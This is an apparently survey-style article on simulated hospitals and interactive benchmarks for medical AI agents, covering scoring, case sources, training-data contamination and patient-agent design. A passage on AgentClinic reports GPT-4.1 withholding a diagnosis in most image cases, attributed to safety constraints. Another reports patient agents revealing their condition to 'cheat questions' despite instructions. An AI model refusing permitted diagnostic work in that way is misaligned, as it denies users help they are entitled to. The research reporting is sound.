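# Simulated hospitals and interactive clinical environments for testing autonomous medical agents

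## What an interactive clinical environment is and why it was built

An interactive clinical environment is a computer program that holds the facts of a patient's case, reveals parts of them in response to what a medical AI system does, and scores the result. The system starts with little more than a chief complaint, the patient's brief statement of why they came. It can then ask questions, order tests, read or write entries in a medical record and, in some environments, give treatment before it settles on a diagnosis or takes some other final action. Researchers use these environments to test medical AI without exposing real patients to its mistakes, and some also train systems inside them.

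Most of the systems under test run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and can therefore answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a surrounding program, which carries out the instructions in the model's output, adds the results to the model's input, and runs the model again. A tool call is one such instruction in a fixed format, such as an order for a blood count.

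The doctor agent is the agent that plays the physician. An episode is one complete run of one case, from the opening complaint to the final action. A trajectory is the chronological record of everything the doctor agent asked, ordered, saw and did during an episode. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems that audit hospital records, distinguishes the agent from the system, which is the language model together with its loop, instructions and tools. Scores apply to the system because the same language model may do better or worse with different tools.

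### One episode from complaint to final action

In an invented example, the case file describes a 61-year-old man with a dry cough caused by lisinopril, his blood-pressure drug. He started the drug two months ago, and the cough began two weeks later. The environment opens the episode with a single line: a 61-year-old man has had a dry cough for six weeks.

The doctor agent asks the patient whether he was ill when the cough began. The patient is played by a second language model, which has the case file and is instructed to answer as he would. The patient agent replies that he had a cold around then, but no fever. Coughs often linger after a cold, so a hasty doctor agent would stop asking questions here.

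The doctor agent makes a tool call to the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's database of notes, results, orders and medications, to get the list of current drugs. The EHR returns lisinopril and its start date. The agent then orders a chest X-ray. The order goes to the gatekeeper, the component that controls which facts of a case are released in response to a request. The gatekeeper finds the result in the file and releases it, showing that the lungs are clear. The environment uses a price list to add the X-ray to the bill.

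The doctor agent now submits its diagnosis, a cough caused by lisinopril, and enters orders in the record to stop lisinopril and start losartan, which lowers blood pressure in a different way and seldom causes a cough. The episode then ends, and a judge (a language model or program that compares the agent's output with a reference) marks the diagnosis as correct. The last step is to inspect the end state, here the final medication list, to check whether lisinopril was stopped and losartan was started.

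Few environments have all of these parts. In some, the gatekeeper gives the patient's answers as well as the test results. Others have no record to write in and end at the diagnosis.

### The formal picture

Researchers usually describe such an episode as a partially observed decision problem, or in full a partially observable Markov decision process. The patient has a state *s* that the doctor agent cannot see. The doctor agent receives an opening observation o₀, takes an action a₁, receives the observation o₁ that this action releases, and so on. Its only basis for the next choice is the history of what it has done and seen, hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). Each action has a cost c(aₜ). After *n* such actions it makes a final decision *d*, whose value U(d, s) depends on the true state, and the score of the episode is

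Score = U(d, s) − [c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ)]

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), each question lowers the doctor agent's score by 0.03, so an agent that asks three questions and then makes a decision worth 0.90 scores 0.90 − 3(0.03) = 0.81. A limit on the number of turns stops the agent from asking questions indefinitely.

The same arithmetic also shows when the doctor agent should stop asking questions. Suppose a right decision is worth 0.90 and a wrong one 0.30 (the second figure is invented), and the agent gives its leading diagnosis a probability *p*. Committing at once is worth 0.90p + 0.30(1 − p) on average, or 0.30 + 0.60p. Asking a question that would settle the diagnosis for certain, with a penalty of 0.03, is worth 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87. The two are equal at p = 0.95, so the agent should ask below 95% confidence and commit above it. Real questions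 rarely settle anything for certain, which lowers this threshold. A larger penalty also lowers it, to 75% if each question deducts 0.15. An agent that seems to commit too early may therefore be making the best choice under the penalties the designer set.

The same symbols can stand for different things. In *EvoClinician* (2026), the hidden state is the complete case file of a real patient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* uses a hidden severity level or, in a dose-adjustment task, a joint risk of clotting and bleeding. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), an environment for general practice, uses "state" to mean the visible history. It also reports costs separately from the reward for good diagnosis, treatment and management, so that a cheap work-up cannot offset a wrong answer.

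Not every episode ends in a diagnosis. In *TrustMed-RL* (2026), the doctor agent may abstain, and the environment cuts off a consultation that reaches its limit. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) lists handing an uncertain case to a clinician as a possible action. A scoring rule that gives no credit for this handover will push a doctor agent towards guessing.

### What an examination question leaves out

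A static benchmark gives all the information at once and scores a single answer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical medical examination question as a vignette that combines the complaint, the history, the key examination findings and the test results, followed by a fixed set of answers. A vignette of the cough case would mention the lisinopril because it matters, so the candidate would have to recognise the drug's significance but would never have to think of asking about it.

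Vignettes also don't test whether a candidate knows when to stop investigating, because the question's author has already decided how much information to include. A physician may settle on the first plausible explanation, which clinicians call premature closure, or keep ordering scans long after the answer is clear. Nori and colleagues argue that one-turn tests can hide both faults, as well as anchoring, the tendency to hold on to an early hypothesis despite later evidence. Vignettes also provide test results at no cost. Finally, answering a multiple-choice question doesn't change a patient's record, so a candidate who picks "stop lisinopril" cannot stop the wrong drug, open the wrong patient's chart or forget to order the replacement.

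The answer options in a multiple-choice test provide help that isn't available in a clinic. Chatrath and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on medical multiple-choice tests fell substantially when "none of the above" replaced a familiar option. This suggests that some of the original marks came from patterns in the answers.

A longer exchange does not by itself solve these problems. HealthBench uses criteria written by physicians to grade responses in health conversations. The conversations cover several turns, but they are fixed in advance, and the language model under test only supplies a response. In an interactive environment, the doctor agent's own actions determine what it gets to see. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, concludes that when the environment responds to the agent, correctness depends on the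 whole trajectory rather than a single output.

Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*, ran seven language models through 1,638 interactive teaching cases and checked each trajectory against a rubric, a written list of criteria that an evaluator marks as met or missed. The best model, GPT-5.5, met 60.4% of the criteria, and the best model built specially for medicine met 40.0%. Liang and colleagues conclude that results on static benchmarks do not reliably carry over to interactive cases. That is a reasonable reading, but the difference between a model's examination mark and its rubric score is not a direct measure of lost skill. The rubrics cover communication, professionalism and learning from error as well as medical knowledge, so a model could know as much medicine as its examination mark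 implies and still miss many criteria.

Static tests still have one advantage: every candidate gets the same information, and no simulated patient can give a wrong answer. Designers have to work to make an interactive environment this consistent, and evaluators can mistake its errors for the doctor agent's.

### Before language models

Medical schools faced the same problem decades ago with students. According to Flanagan and Cummings (2023), in *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, the medical educator Howard Barrows introduced what he called "programmed patients" in 1963. He carefully trained people to take on the characteristics of a real patient so that students could practise without putting anyone at risk. Educators now call them standardized patients.

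Station-based clinical examinations followed in the 1970s. Students moved round a ward between five-minute stations, taking a history at one and examining a heart at another, while examiners at some stations ticked off a checklist. The designers put the written questions about each task at the following station and did not let students go back, because students who saw the questions first could use them as a guide to what to look for, which is the kind of help a vignette gives.

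AI testing draws directly on these examinations. Liang and colleagues, for example, took their cases from published teaching material for standardized patients and split each case into four packets: an opening scenario for the doctor agent, a script for the patient agent, test results and events for a component that runs the rest of the clinic, and a rubric for the evaluator. Each component receives only its own packet.

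The mathematics has a separate origin. *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, June 1967) described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that chose at each step whether to order another test or name a disease. It needed the prior probability of each disease, the probability of each finding given each disease, the cost of each test, and the cost of mistaking one disease for another. After each result, it updated the disease probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It then compared the expected cost of deciding immediately with the expected cost of testing first, and chose the lower. It aimed to minimise the total cost of testing and misdiagnosis, which is the same trade-off as in the score above with the signs reversed.

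Gorry also built something close to an interactive clinical environment. Real cases with usable probabilities were scarce, so he wrote a "generator" that picked a disease at random according to its prior probability, chose some matching findings, and presented them to the diagnostic program as a patient. When the program asked for a test, the generator intercepted the request and supplied a result consistent with the disease. The generator could run many cases and record how the program performed.

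In a trial on bone tumours, Gorry used twelve actual case histories, nine possible tumour types and thirty-two tests. Each time the program selected a test, he looked up the result in the case history. He set the cost of a misdiagnosis at 100,000 times that of a test, and acknowledged that the numbers were arbitrary. From this and his wider trials, he concluded that sequential diagnosis could substantially reduce the number of tests. The model was limited by its assumptions that every test was accurate and that no test altered the patient's condition.

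Such programs soon reached the medical journals. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) presented the approach to physicians. In *Use of Sequential Bayesian Model in Diagnosis of Jaundice by Computer*, Knill-Jones, Stern and colleagues (1973) collected up to 102 items of information on each of 309 patients and used them to calculate the probabilities of eleven diseases in 65 new patients. These programs needed a new table of probabilities for every area of medicine and could ask only about findings in the table. Language models removed both restrictions. A doctor agent can ask any question in ordinary words, and a patient agent can answer from a written case. However, researchers can no longer read the rules of the simulation from a table.

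### The families since 2024

The environments that have appeared since 2024 fall into five rough families. Consultation environments came early, with AgentClinic, in which a doctor agent interviews a simulated patient. Sequential diagnosis environments narrow the task to finding out what is wrong with the patient. One example is SDBench, by Nori and colleagues, which puts a price on every diagnostic test.

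Some environments use real patients' records. MIMIC-CDM draws on MIMIC-IV, a public research database of de-identified records from one Boston hospital, and requires the doctor agent to request examinations, laboratory tests and imaging before it decides. ClinEnv splits real hospital admissions into successive decisions. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that no patient had every test, so an environment built from real records cannot always supply the result that a doctor agent requests.

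EHR tasks test work inside the record system. MedAgentBench has tasks in a virtual EHR, and PhysicianBench has longer tasks that end in orders and documentation. Simulations of whole hospitals are the most ambitious family. The Clinical Environment Simulator models patients whose condition changes while beds, staff and equipment run short. In Agent Hospital, doctor agents learn by treating simulated patients.

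| Family | What the doctor agent can do | What the environment scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | Question a patient, request examinations and tests, and in some cases advise and treat | The diagnosis, or the share of rubric items met | AgentClinic; the teaching cases of Liang and colleagues |
| Sequential diagnosis | Ask, order tests, choose when to commit | Accuracy of the diagnosis, often with the cost of reaching it | SDBench |
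| Record-grounded decisions | Request findings from a real patient's record, then diagnose and plan treatment | Clinical decisions, and how the doctor agent gathered its information | MIMIC-CDM, ClinEnv |
| EHR tasks | Search records, place orders, write notes | Whether the task is complete, sometimes by checkpoints along the way | MedAgentBench, PhysicianBench |
| Whole hospitals | Manage changing patients with limited resources | Diagnosis and management over time | Clinical Environment Simulator, Agent Hospital |

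The boundaries between categories are not sharp. Zhu and colleagues sort medical benchmarks into three levels, from isolated skills through interactive tasks to running a whole workflow, but they place both AgentClinic and MedAgentBench at the second level in their catalogue and at the third in their discussion. The audit cases of Chatrath and colleagues are also hard to classify. They use real records but ask the agent to judge past care, and two of the four permitted verdicts are reserved for cases that the record cannot settle. The actions an environment permits are a better guide to what it can test than its label, since dangerous prescribing, for example, can't be detected in an environment where the agent has no way to prescribe.

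## Where the cases come from and whether models have already read them

A simulated environment can give the doctor agent only the information in its case file or details that a model invents to fill the gaps. Designers have taken cases from licensing exams, published case reports, hospital records and medical teaching material, and some have had a language model write them. The source determines which facts about a patient are certain, which are missing, and what kind of patient the agent mostly encounters.

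### Five sources of cases

Licensing-exam questions are easy to obtain. *MEDEVOEVAL* (Zhang, 2026) built 700 simulated outpatient visits to study whether doctor agents improve with experience, and named the collection after MedQA, a large set of such questions. The right answer is certain because the examiners chose it, but almost everything else about the patient is missing. As Nori and colleagues point out, these questions run to only a few sentences, so a doctor agent that asks about the patient's job or orders an unusual test soon runs out of information. The patients tend to be textbook examples of diseases that every new doctor should recognise.

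Published case reports describe a much fuller investigation. SDBench uses 304 clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which are hard teaching cases printed with the work-up and a confirmed diagnosis. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extracts about twelve findings or events from each of 510 reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles. Such reports are selective summaries, so they may omit normal results, and they lack answers to questions nobody asked.

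The patients in these reports are unusual because journals have little reason to publish ordinary cases. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions on 300 NEJM cases, warns against treating its results as a measure of performance in routine practice. It accepts the published diagnosis as correct, but not as a complete guide to managing the patient. SDBench has no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often a doctor agent diagnoses disease in healthy people. In DiagTrace, two-thirds of the cases come from radiology, oncology and neurology, and only 24 cases come from internal medicine.

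In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the excess of rare diseases matters. They turned 1,407 PubMed Central reports into staged multiple-choice questions and had clinicians label each case as rare or common. For most models, accuracy on the two groups differed by less than five percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring about rare diseases, but the common cases also came from published reports, so those patients were probably unusual too. PubMed Central also has few reports from low-resource regions.

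Hospital records offer far more patients. *ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives 150,000 cases from MIMIC-IV and other hospital databases. A record contains results only for the tests that staff ran, and only as much of the patient's own account as someone wrote down. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict missing test results, so some of what their doctor agent sees is an estimate. The reference diagnosis is the hospital's own conclusion, recorded as a code from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and it may be wrong. Most patients in these databases were ill enough to go to hospital.

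Teaching cases have the clearest definition of good care. Liang and colleagues took their cases from 1,073 articles in MedEdPORTAL, an open-access repository of peer-reviewed teaching materials. The educators who wrote each case also wrote its marking scheme. However, the script covers only what the lesson needs, and Liang and colleagues chose not to invent results outside it. Situations that make good lessons, such as telling a patient about a medical error or assessing suicide risk, are over-represented.

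Cases written by a language model are the easiest to produce in large numbers. Agent Hospital has about 10,000 of them, according to Chen and colleagues. Only the disease is certain, because the designer specified it, and the model generates plausible symptoms and results to go with it. Gorry's generator of the 1960s also invented patients, but he set the probability of every disease and finding, so he knew how common each one was. Nobody sets how often a language model writes a case of pneumonia without fever, and typical presentations are probably overrepresented. A doctor agent that runs on a similar model may then see patients whose symptoms and results match its predictions.

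### From source case to episode

Suppose a journal had published the lisinopril cough case from the earlier example. To turn the report into a runnable simulation, a conversion program has to separate facts that appear together in the text. Zhang's pipeline works roughly as follows.

1. It writes a brief opening complaint, which is all that the doctor agent sees at first.
2. It puts the man's age, his cold, his drugs and anything else he could report into a patient view. The patient agent answers only from this view.
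3. It moves the X-ray result into an examination view, under a standard test name from a fixed catalogue, so that differently worded orders can reach the same result.
4. It writes a scorer's view (Zhang calls the scorer the manager) with the reference diagnosis, acceptable synonyms, and rubrics for the supporting evidence and the management plan.
5. It attaches a record of the source, so that a reviewer can trace each field back to the original.

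During the episode, answers to the doctor agent's questions come from the patient view, and test results come from the examination view. The scorer's view is not used until the agent submits its final answer.

The split can reveal too much or too little. If the sentence "his cough, caused by lisinopril, began in March" goes into the patient view unchanged, the patient agent can give away the answer. If the program deletes the whole sentence, the doctor agent may be unable to find the cause. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) met the second problem when they prepared static vignettes from 78 NEJM cases for *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. A clinician excluded 17, mostly because the opening presentation contained too little information to reach the diagnosis or the patient died during it.

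Zhang asked two physicians to audit the same 50 conversions, and both judged that all 50 preserved the diagnosis. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If 6% of conversions (42 of the 700 cases) had lost the diagnosis, a random sample of 50 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. A conversion can also preserve the diagnosis but put a finding in the wrong view.

Liang and colleagues checked more of the conversion. Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 cases, two to a case, for fidelity to the source, structure and suitability for simulation. Their mean rating was 4.78 out of 5. They also corrected the errors they found, which produced a verified subset. The other 1,538 cases had an automated audit, but clinicians did not correct them.

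The human audit of DiagTrace suggests that conversion preserves individual facts better than their order. Two annotators compared 52 extracted events with the original articles, and one found support for 50 and the other for all 52. But when they followed two cases from beginning to end, both found discrepancies in the order of events in each case. An environment that rewards a doctor agent for asking questions in the recorded order would inherit these errors.

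### How a paywalled case reaches a model

Contamination is the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data. It matters most for published cases, because a model that was trained on a case may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. NEJM keeps its cases behind a paywall, but this blocks only the most direct route into training data.

A model that has seen a case's opening summary and diagnosis can recall the case without having read the full article. SDBench opens each episode with a short case abstract. If an abstract is free to read, and a blog post or later article discusses the same patient and names the disease, training data that includes both pages links the abstract to the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues barred the physicians in their study from using search engines because the original cases are accessible online.

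Models can also encounter published cases through datasets. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) tested models on 302 NEJM cases but did not release them because the journal is not open access. *AI Consilium*, however, took its 300 NEJM cases from an existing dataset that mirrors the supplementary data of an earlier paper. The case descriptions have a median length of 1,036 words, so much more than the abstracts is in circulation. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how test material spreads through repositories, forums and derived datasets. Even a restricted test can reach a new model indirectly, for instance when developers train it on another model's outputs, a process called distillation.

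Exam questions also end up in training data. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* compared 30,058 candidate training examples with the questions in ten public medical test sets. It removed 4,015 examples (13.4%) whose questions matched a test question exactly or shared a run of 13 words with one. Most came from a collection of worked reasoning for the US medical licensing exam. Filtering the new training data cannot remove what the original model had already learned.

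### What recall looks like, and how to test for it

A correct diagnosis from too little evidence is a sign that a model is recalling a case. One SDBench case opens with a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who has a fever, respiratory failure and a hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. A model that has read about him could recognize those details and name the disease at once, or go straight to the test that confirms it. An environment that charges for tests would score this as excellent judgement. But a good specialist might also reason from the country and the blood result, so one early answer is weak evidence of recall. Researchers need a comparison to distinguish recall from reasoning, and several are available.

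If a model does much better on cases published before its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from, it may be recalling them. For a pilot study, Wang, Guo and colleagues made a set of 200 cases for each half-year from early 2023 to early 2025. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on the older cases and nearly 10 points lower on those published after its cutoff. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the design cannot separate the two. The drop is also barely larger than chance could produce, because the difference between two sets of 200 has a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points at these scores. Other models showed the same pattern, but they answered the same questions, so harder recent cases would have lowered all their scores.

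Lopez and colleagues tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 NEJM cases published between January 2024 and January 2026. After correction for multiple comparisons, the models had no consistent advantage on cases published before their training cutoffs. The researchers call this a partial check, and the small sample supports that description. If a cutoff divided the cases in half, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the halves would be as much as 20 points at 80% accuracy.

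To check whether a model remembers a case, researchers can give it only the first few lines and ask for a diagnosis. SDBench already has this condition, called "Instant Answer", which Nori and colleagues included as the cheapest way to run their diagnostic system. Comparing accuracy on old and new cases in this condition would be a sharper test of recall than comparing accuracy over full episodes, because the model should get few cases right by reasoning from so little evidence.

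To test whether a model has memorized a case, a researcher can change the decisive finding so that a different disease becomes correct. A model that reasons from the findings should then change its answer, so one that repeats the original diagnosis may be relying on memory. Replacing a familiar option in an exam question with "none of the above" works on a similar principle. Altering a full case is harder, because a physician has to make the history, examination and every test result agree with the new disease. Examples of this test on full interactive cases are hard to find.

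In a verbatim completion test, the model gets the beginning of a text and has to continue it word for word. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) supplied the title and first sentence of published case reports and asked for the second sentence. The models' sentences bore little resemblance to the originals, although the reports were older than the training cutoffs. *BRIDGE* (2025) asked for the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) of clinical texts and also found little overlap in most datasets. Overlap was higher in datasets that developers were known to have trained on, which shows that the method can detect at least some exposure.

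Hospital records gave a less clear result. *EarlyDx* (2026) cut radiology reports from the MIMIC family of databases in half and compared each model's continuation with the real ending. It used a randomly chosen report as a control, since radiologists reuse many stock phrases. An open-weight model reproduced no run of ten tokens from the real endings. Two proprietary models reproduced a few, up to twelve tokens long. That is too little to prove memorisation, but *EarlyDx* could not rule out earlier exposure for those two models.

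A match in these tests is strong evidence that a model has seen a text, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, as *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* notes of its own completion test. A model can remember which disease the man in Argentina had without being able to recite a sentence about him, and this looser memory is the main danger in a diagnostic environment.

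*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* estimated contamination ratios of 0.252 for MedGemma-27B and 0.118 for Llama-3.3-70B on public medical questions. On 200 questions that appeared uncontaminated, both models' answer accuracy fell notably, but their reasoning scores hardly changed. Experts had written the reference reasoning specially for the test, so the models had no published version to memorize. An environment that scores the work-up against newly written criteria may therefore be less affected by contamination than one that scores only the diagnosis.

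*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical safety, released 30% of its cases and kept 70% private. It then deliberately contaminated two systems so that they could exploit the public cases, one of them by including those cases and the expert recommendations in the model's instructions. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones. None of the models under evaluation showed this pattern. The check can expose a developer who trains on the released answers, but it would be less likely to catch a model that has partly memorized a few cases.

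### How much SDBench's held-out cases can show

A model may already have read about cases that a benchmark calls "held-out." *AI Consilium* holds out 190 cases from the calibration of its judge, but these cases date from 2015 to 2023, so many models may have read about them. To guard against both prior exposure and tuning to the test cases, Nori and colleagues developed their diagnostic system on 248 older cases and hid the most recent 56, from 2024 and 2025, until they had settled their methods.

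Nori and colleagues' system did about as well on the hidden cases as on the others, and kept its lead over unassisted models. They conclude that memorisation does not drive the gains. A figure caption describes the newer cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but the safer claim is the weaker one in the main text, that most of them appeared after the models' cutoffs.

The two sets are also too small to rule out a moderate amount of recall. At about 85% accuracy, near the system's best result, the 95% margin on the difference between them is

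1.96 × √[0.85 × 0.15 × (1/248 + 1/56)] ≈ 0.104

or about 10 percentage points. High accuracy makes recall harder to see, because remembering a diagnosis raises the score only on cases that the agent would otherwise get wrong. If the agent can solve a share *a* of cases by reasoning and remembers a share *r* of the old ones, whatever their difficulty, its accuracy on old cases is a + r(1 − a). With a = 0.80 and r = 0.25, this comes to 0.85. The agent would remember one old case in four, yet score only 5 points higher on them than on new ones, half the margin. It would have to remember half of the old cases before the expected gap reached 10 points. Any hidden cases that predate a model's cutoff would narrow the gap further.

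Nori and colleagues report that AI agents tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full collection. If the agents were relying on recall, we would expect the opposite, so the result counts as evidence against it. But the recent cases may also have been easier, which could hide some recall. Physicians could help settle this by attempting a sample of both sets, but in this study they saw only the recent cases.

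If a model has already read the cases, the diagnostic system's absolute accuracy can be inflated. The comparison between the system and an unassisted model is less affected. Both can run on the same language model and face the same cases, so a remembered diagnosis helps both.

More cases would narrow the margin, but NEJM cannot supply them quickly. To narrow it to 5 points with the same 248 older cases, Nori and colleagues would need about 930 new ones. They collected 304 consecutive cases from a little over eight years of the journal, so collecting 930 at that rate would take about 25 years.

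### Why a held-out set expires

Cases that are new to today's models may be in the training data of later ones. SDBench's 56 hidden cases were mostly new to the models that Nori and colleagues tested in 2025, but all of them were published before the cutoff of a model trained on text up to the end of that year. Such a model may have read the cases, so a high score is weaker evidence that it can diagnose unfamiliar ones. The benchmark's publicity may increase this exposure, since people discuss the cases and copy them into other datasets.

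The 67 cases in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* come from textbooks published between 2020 and 2023, before the plausible training cutoffs of all four models tested. With no newer cases for comparison, the study could not use publication dates to test for memorization. It instead argues against memorization on the grounds that the models did worst at interpreting hearing tests, where remembering a textbook case should have helped. This argument is sensible, but it cannot show how much memory contributed on other tasks.

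One remedy is to keep replacing the cases. Wang, Guo and colleagues plan to renew all of LiveClin every January and July, which they estimate will take about eleven days of work and cost $53,500 each time. They rely on models being released roughly six to eight months after their training data is collected, which leaves time to test them on cases they cannot have read. Each new set may be easier or harder than the last, so they also have to retest older models, some of which may no longer be available by then.

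Another remedy is to keep the cases unpublished. Lopez and colleagues added six vignettes from an earlier clinical trial to their NEJM material, which they consider unlikely to be in any training data because nobody has released them. But six cases are far too few to rank doctor agents, and outside researchers cannot check the conversion of cases they cannot see.

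## How a language model plays the patient

Even with a well-prepared case, the doctor agent's score depends on how the patient agent answers. AgentClinic is a good design to examine because the paper (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompts, the written instructions that each model receives.

### Four agents and one case file

AgentClinic divides each case file among four agents. GPT-4 drafted the files from exam questions and hospital records, and the researchers checked them by hand. One file describes a 45-year-old man whose chest tightness and breathlessness began while he was walking his dog. His ECG is normal, his result on a blood test for clotting is raised, and a CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung).

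| Agent | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The man's history, symptoms, past illnesses and habits | Answers in one to three sentences, gives symptoms only when asked, and never names the disease |
| Doctor | A one-line objective and a running count of its questions | Questions the patient, requests tests by name, and declares a diagnosis |
| Measurement | Examination findings and test results | Returns the result of the requested test |
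| Moderator | The correct diagnosis and the doctor agent's answer | Replies yes or no to whether they are the same disease |

In most experiments, the doctor agent has 20 interactions before it must give a diagnosis. Tests count towards the limit, so an agent that orders five tests can ask the patient 15 questions.

The patient agent's part of the file leaves out the diagnosis, but a model that can pass a medical exam could probably infer an embolism from the symptoms, so the design depends on the model acting as though it knew no medicine.

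### What the models scored

The original results are now mostly of historical interest. With GPT-4 as the patient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly diagnosed 62.1% of the 215 exam-derived cases, GPT-4 51.6% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. On 200 cases from MIMIC-IV, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.9% and GPT-4 34.0%. Those 200 patients were not typical of the hospital, because the moderator accepts only one diagnosis and Schmidgall and colleagues therefore excluded the roughly 34,000 of 40,000 patients who had several.

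Scores on the original multiple-choice questions only weakly predicted scores in AgentClinic. In the worst case, accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its level on the original questions. However, converting the questions into simulated cases removed the answer options as well as hiding the facts, so the drop doesn't reflect interviewing skill alone. Giving the doctor agent the whole file but no options would separate the two effects.

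In the journal version of *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4, playing the doctor, obtained 67% of the relevant facts on average. The difference between cases it diagnosed correctly (72%) and the others (63%) was small. The measure gives every fact equal weight, so an agent could collect nearly all of them and still miss the most important one. Three physicians who attempted the cases averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points, a margin too wide to show whether the models were better or worse than doctors.

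In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in AgentClinic, with GPT-4o-mini playing the other three roles. On the exam-derived cases, Llama-4 scored 51.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 1.4%. An agent system that added web search and other tools to Llama-4 scored 60.3%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

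GPT-4.1 scored lower than Llama 2 in AgentClinic, which Liu and colleagues attribute to GPT-4.1's internal safety constraints. On 120 cases with medical images, it gave no diagnosis in 93.3% and got four of the remaining eight right. Its overall score of 3.3% mostly reflects how rarely it answered, and eight cases are too few to estimate its ability. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a different clinical benchmark with 333 tasks, GPT-4.1 made the correct diagnosis 74.2% of the time.

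AgentClinic scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. In *KlinikeBench*, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly, but only 29.4% and 28.8% of their runs, respectively, also included every required question and clinical action. KlinikeBench uses different cases and rules from AgentClinic, so comparing the 90.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.1% on AgentClinic doesn't measure progress.

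### How the score depends on the simulator

When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the limit from 20 interactions to 15, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 38%, and at 10 it fell to 25%, partly because GPT-4 sometimes never gave a diagnosis. Accuracy was also lower at higher limits, at 48% for 25 interactions and 43% for 30. Schmidgall and colleagues suspect the growing transcript made the task harder. This decline is less certain than the fall below 20 interactions, because two independent runs of 215 cases can differ by about 9 points by chance at these accuracies.

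Some evidence suggests that newer models also abandon correct diagnoses as a case goes on. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tracked each model's diagnoses over successive rounds in about 20 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 3 of 12 cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 6 of 10.

The limit affects some doctor agents more than others. One of the agent systems that Liu and colleagues tested needed an average of 6.5 exchanges to reach a diagnosis on the exam-derived cases, so a limit of 10 would probably lower its score much less than it lowered GPT-4's. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, reached the limit of 20 in every case without answering. A different limit could therefore change the ranking of the models as well as their scores.

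The choice of patient model may matter too. With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy was 52% when GPT-4 played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. The 95% confidence interval for the 52% result runs from 44% to 58%, which covers all three results, so the evidence is too weak to call the effect substantial, as the project's web page, *AgentClinic* (2026), does. Comparing the runs case by case could detect a smaller effect than comparing these totals can.

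The transcripts suggest how the patient model could affect the score. When the doctor agent asked about muscle twitching or cramps, a GPT-3.5 patient answered by restating the question as a denial. A GPT-4 patient, asked about recent infections, mentioned several colds and a stomach bug. A patient agent that volunteers more detail gives the doctor agent more evidence per question, which is especially useful when the number of questions is limited.

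Schmidgall and colleagues suspect that a doctor agent may do better when the same model plays the patient, but their results offer little support for this. GPT-3.5 scored 37% as the doctor with a GPT-3.5 patient and 38% with a GPT-4 patient.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. GPT-4 scored 51.6% in the original study with a GPT-4 patient, while Llama-4 scored 51.4% in the later one with a GPT-4o-mini patient. The moderator also changed. If a new patient model can shift accuracy by six points, either model could be clearly ahead with the same patient and moderator. Comparisons within one study are safer because every doctor agent faces the same patient agent. Schmidgall and colleagues recommend testing each doctor agent against several different patient models. Researchers should also report how many episodes ended without a diagnosis, since a single accuracy figure combines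 those with wrong answers.

### How patient agents differ from people

Three clinicians, whose initials match those of three of the paper's authors, rated 20 AgentClinic dialogues. They gave the patient agent an average of 6.7 out of 10 for realism and said it was wordy and needlessly repeated the doctor's questions. Real patients are often less helpful because they forget dates, misunderstand medical words and leave out things that embarrass them.

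A patient agent can also reveal too much at once. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that "cheat questions", which simply ask for the patient's medical condition, often produced a detailed description even though the instructions forbade it. In a benchmark, a doctor agent that opened with such a question could gather most of the history in a single turn, and its score would overstate its interviewing skill.

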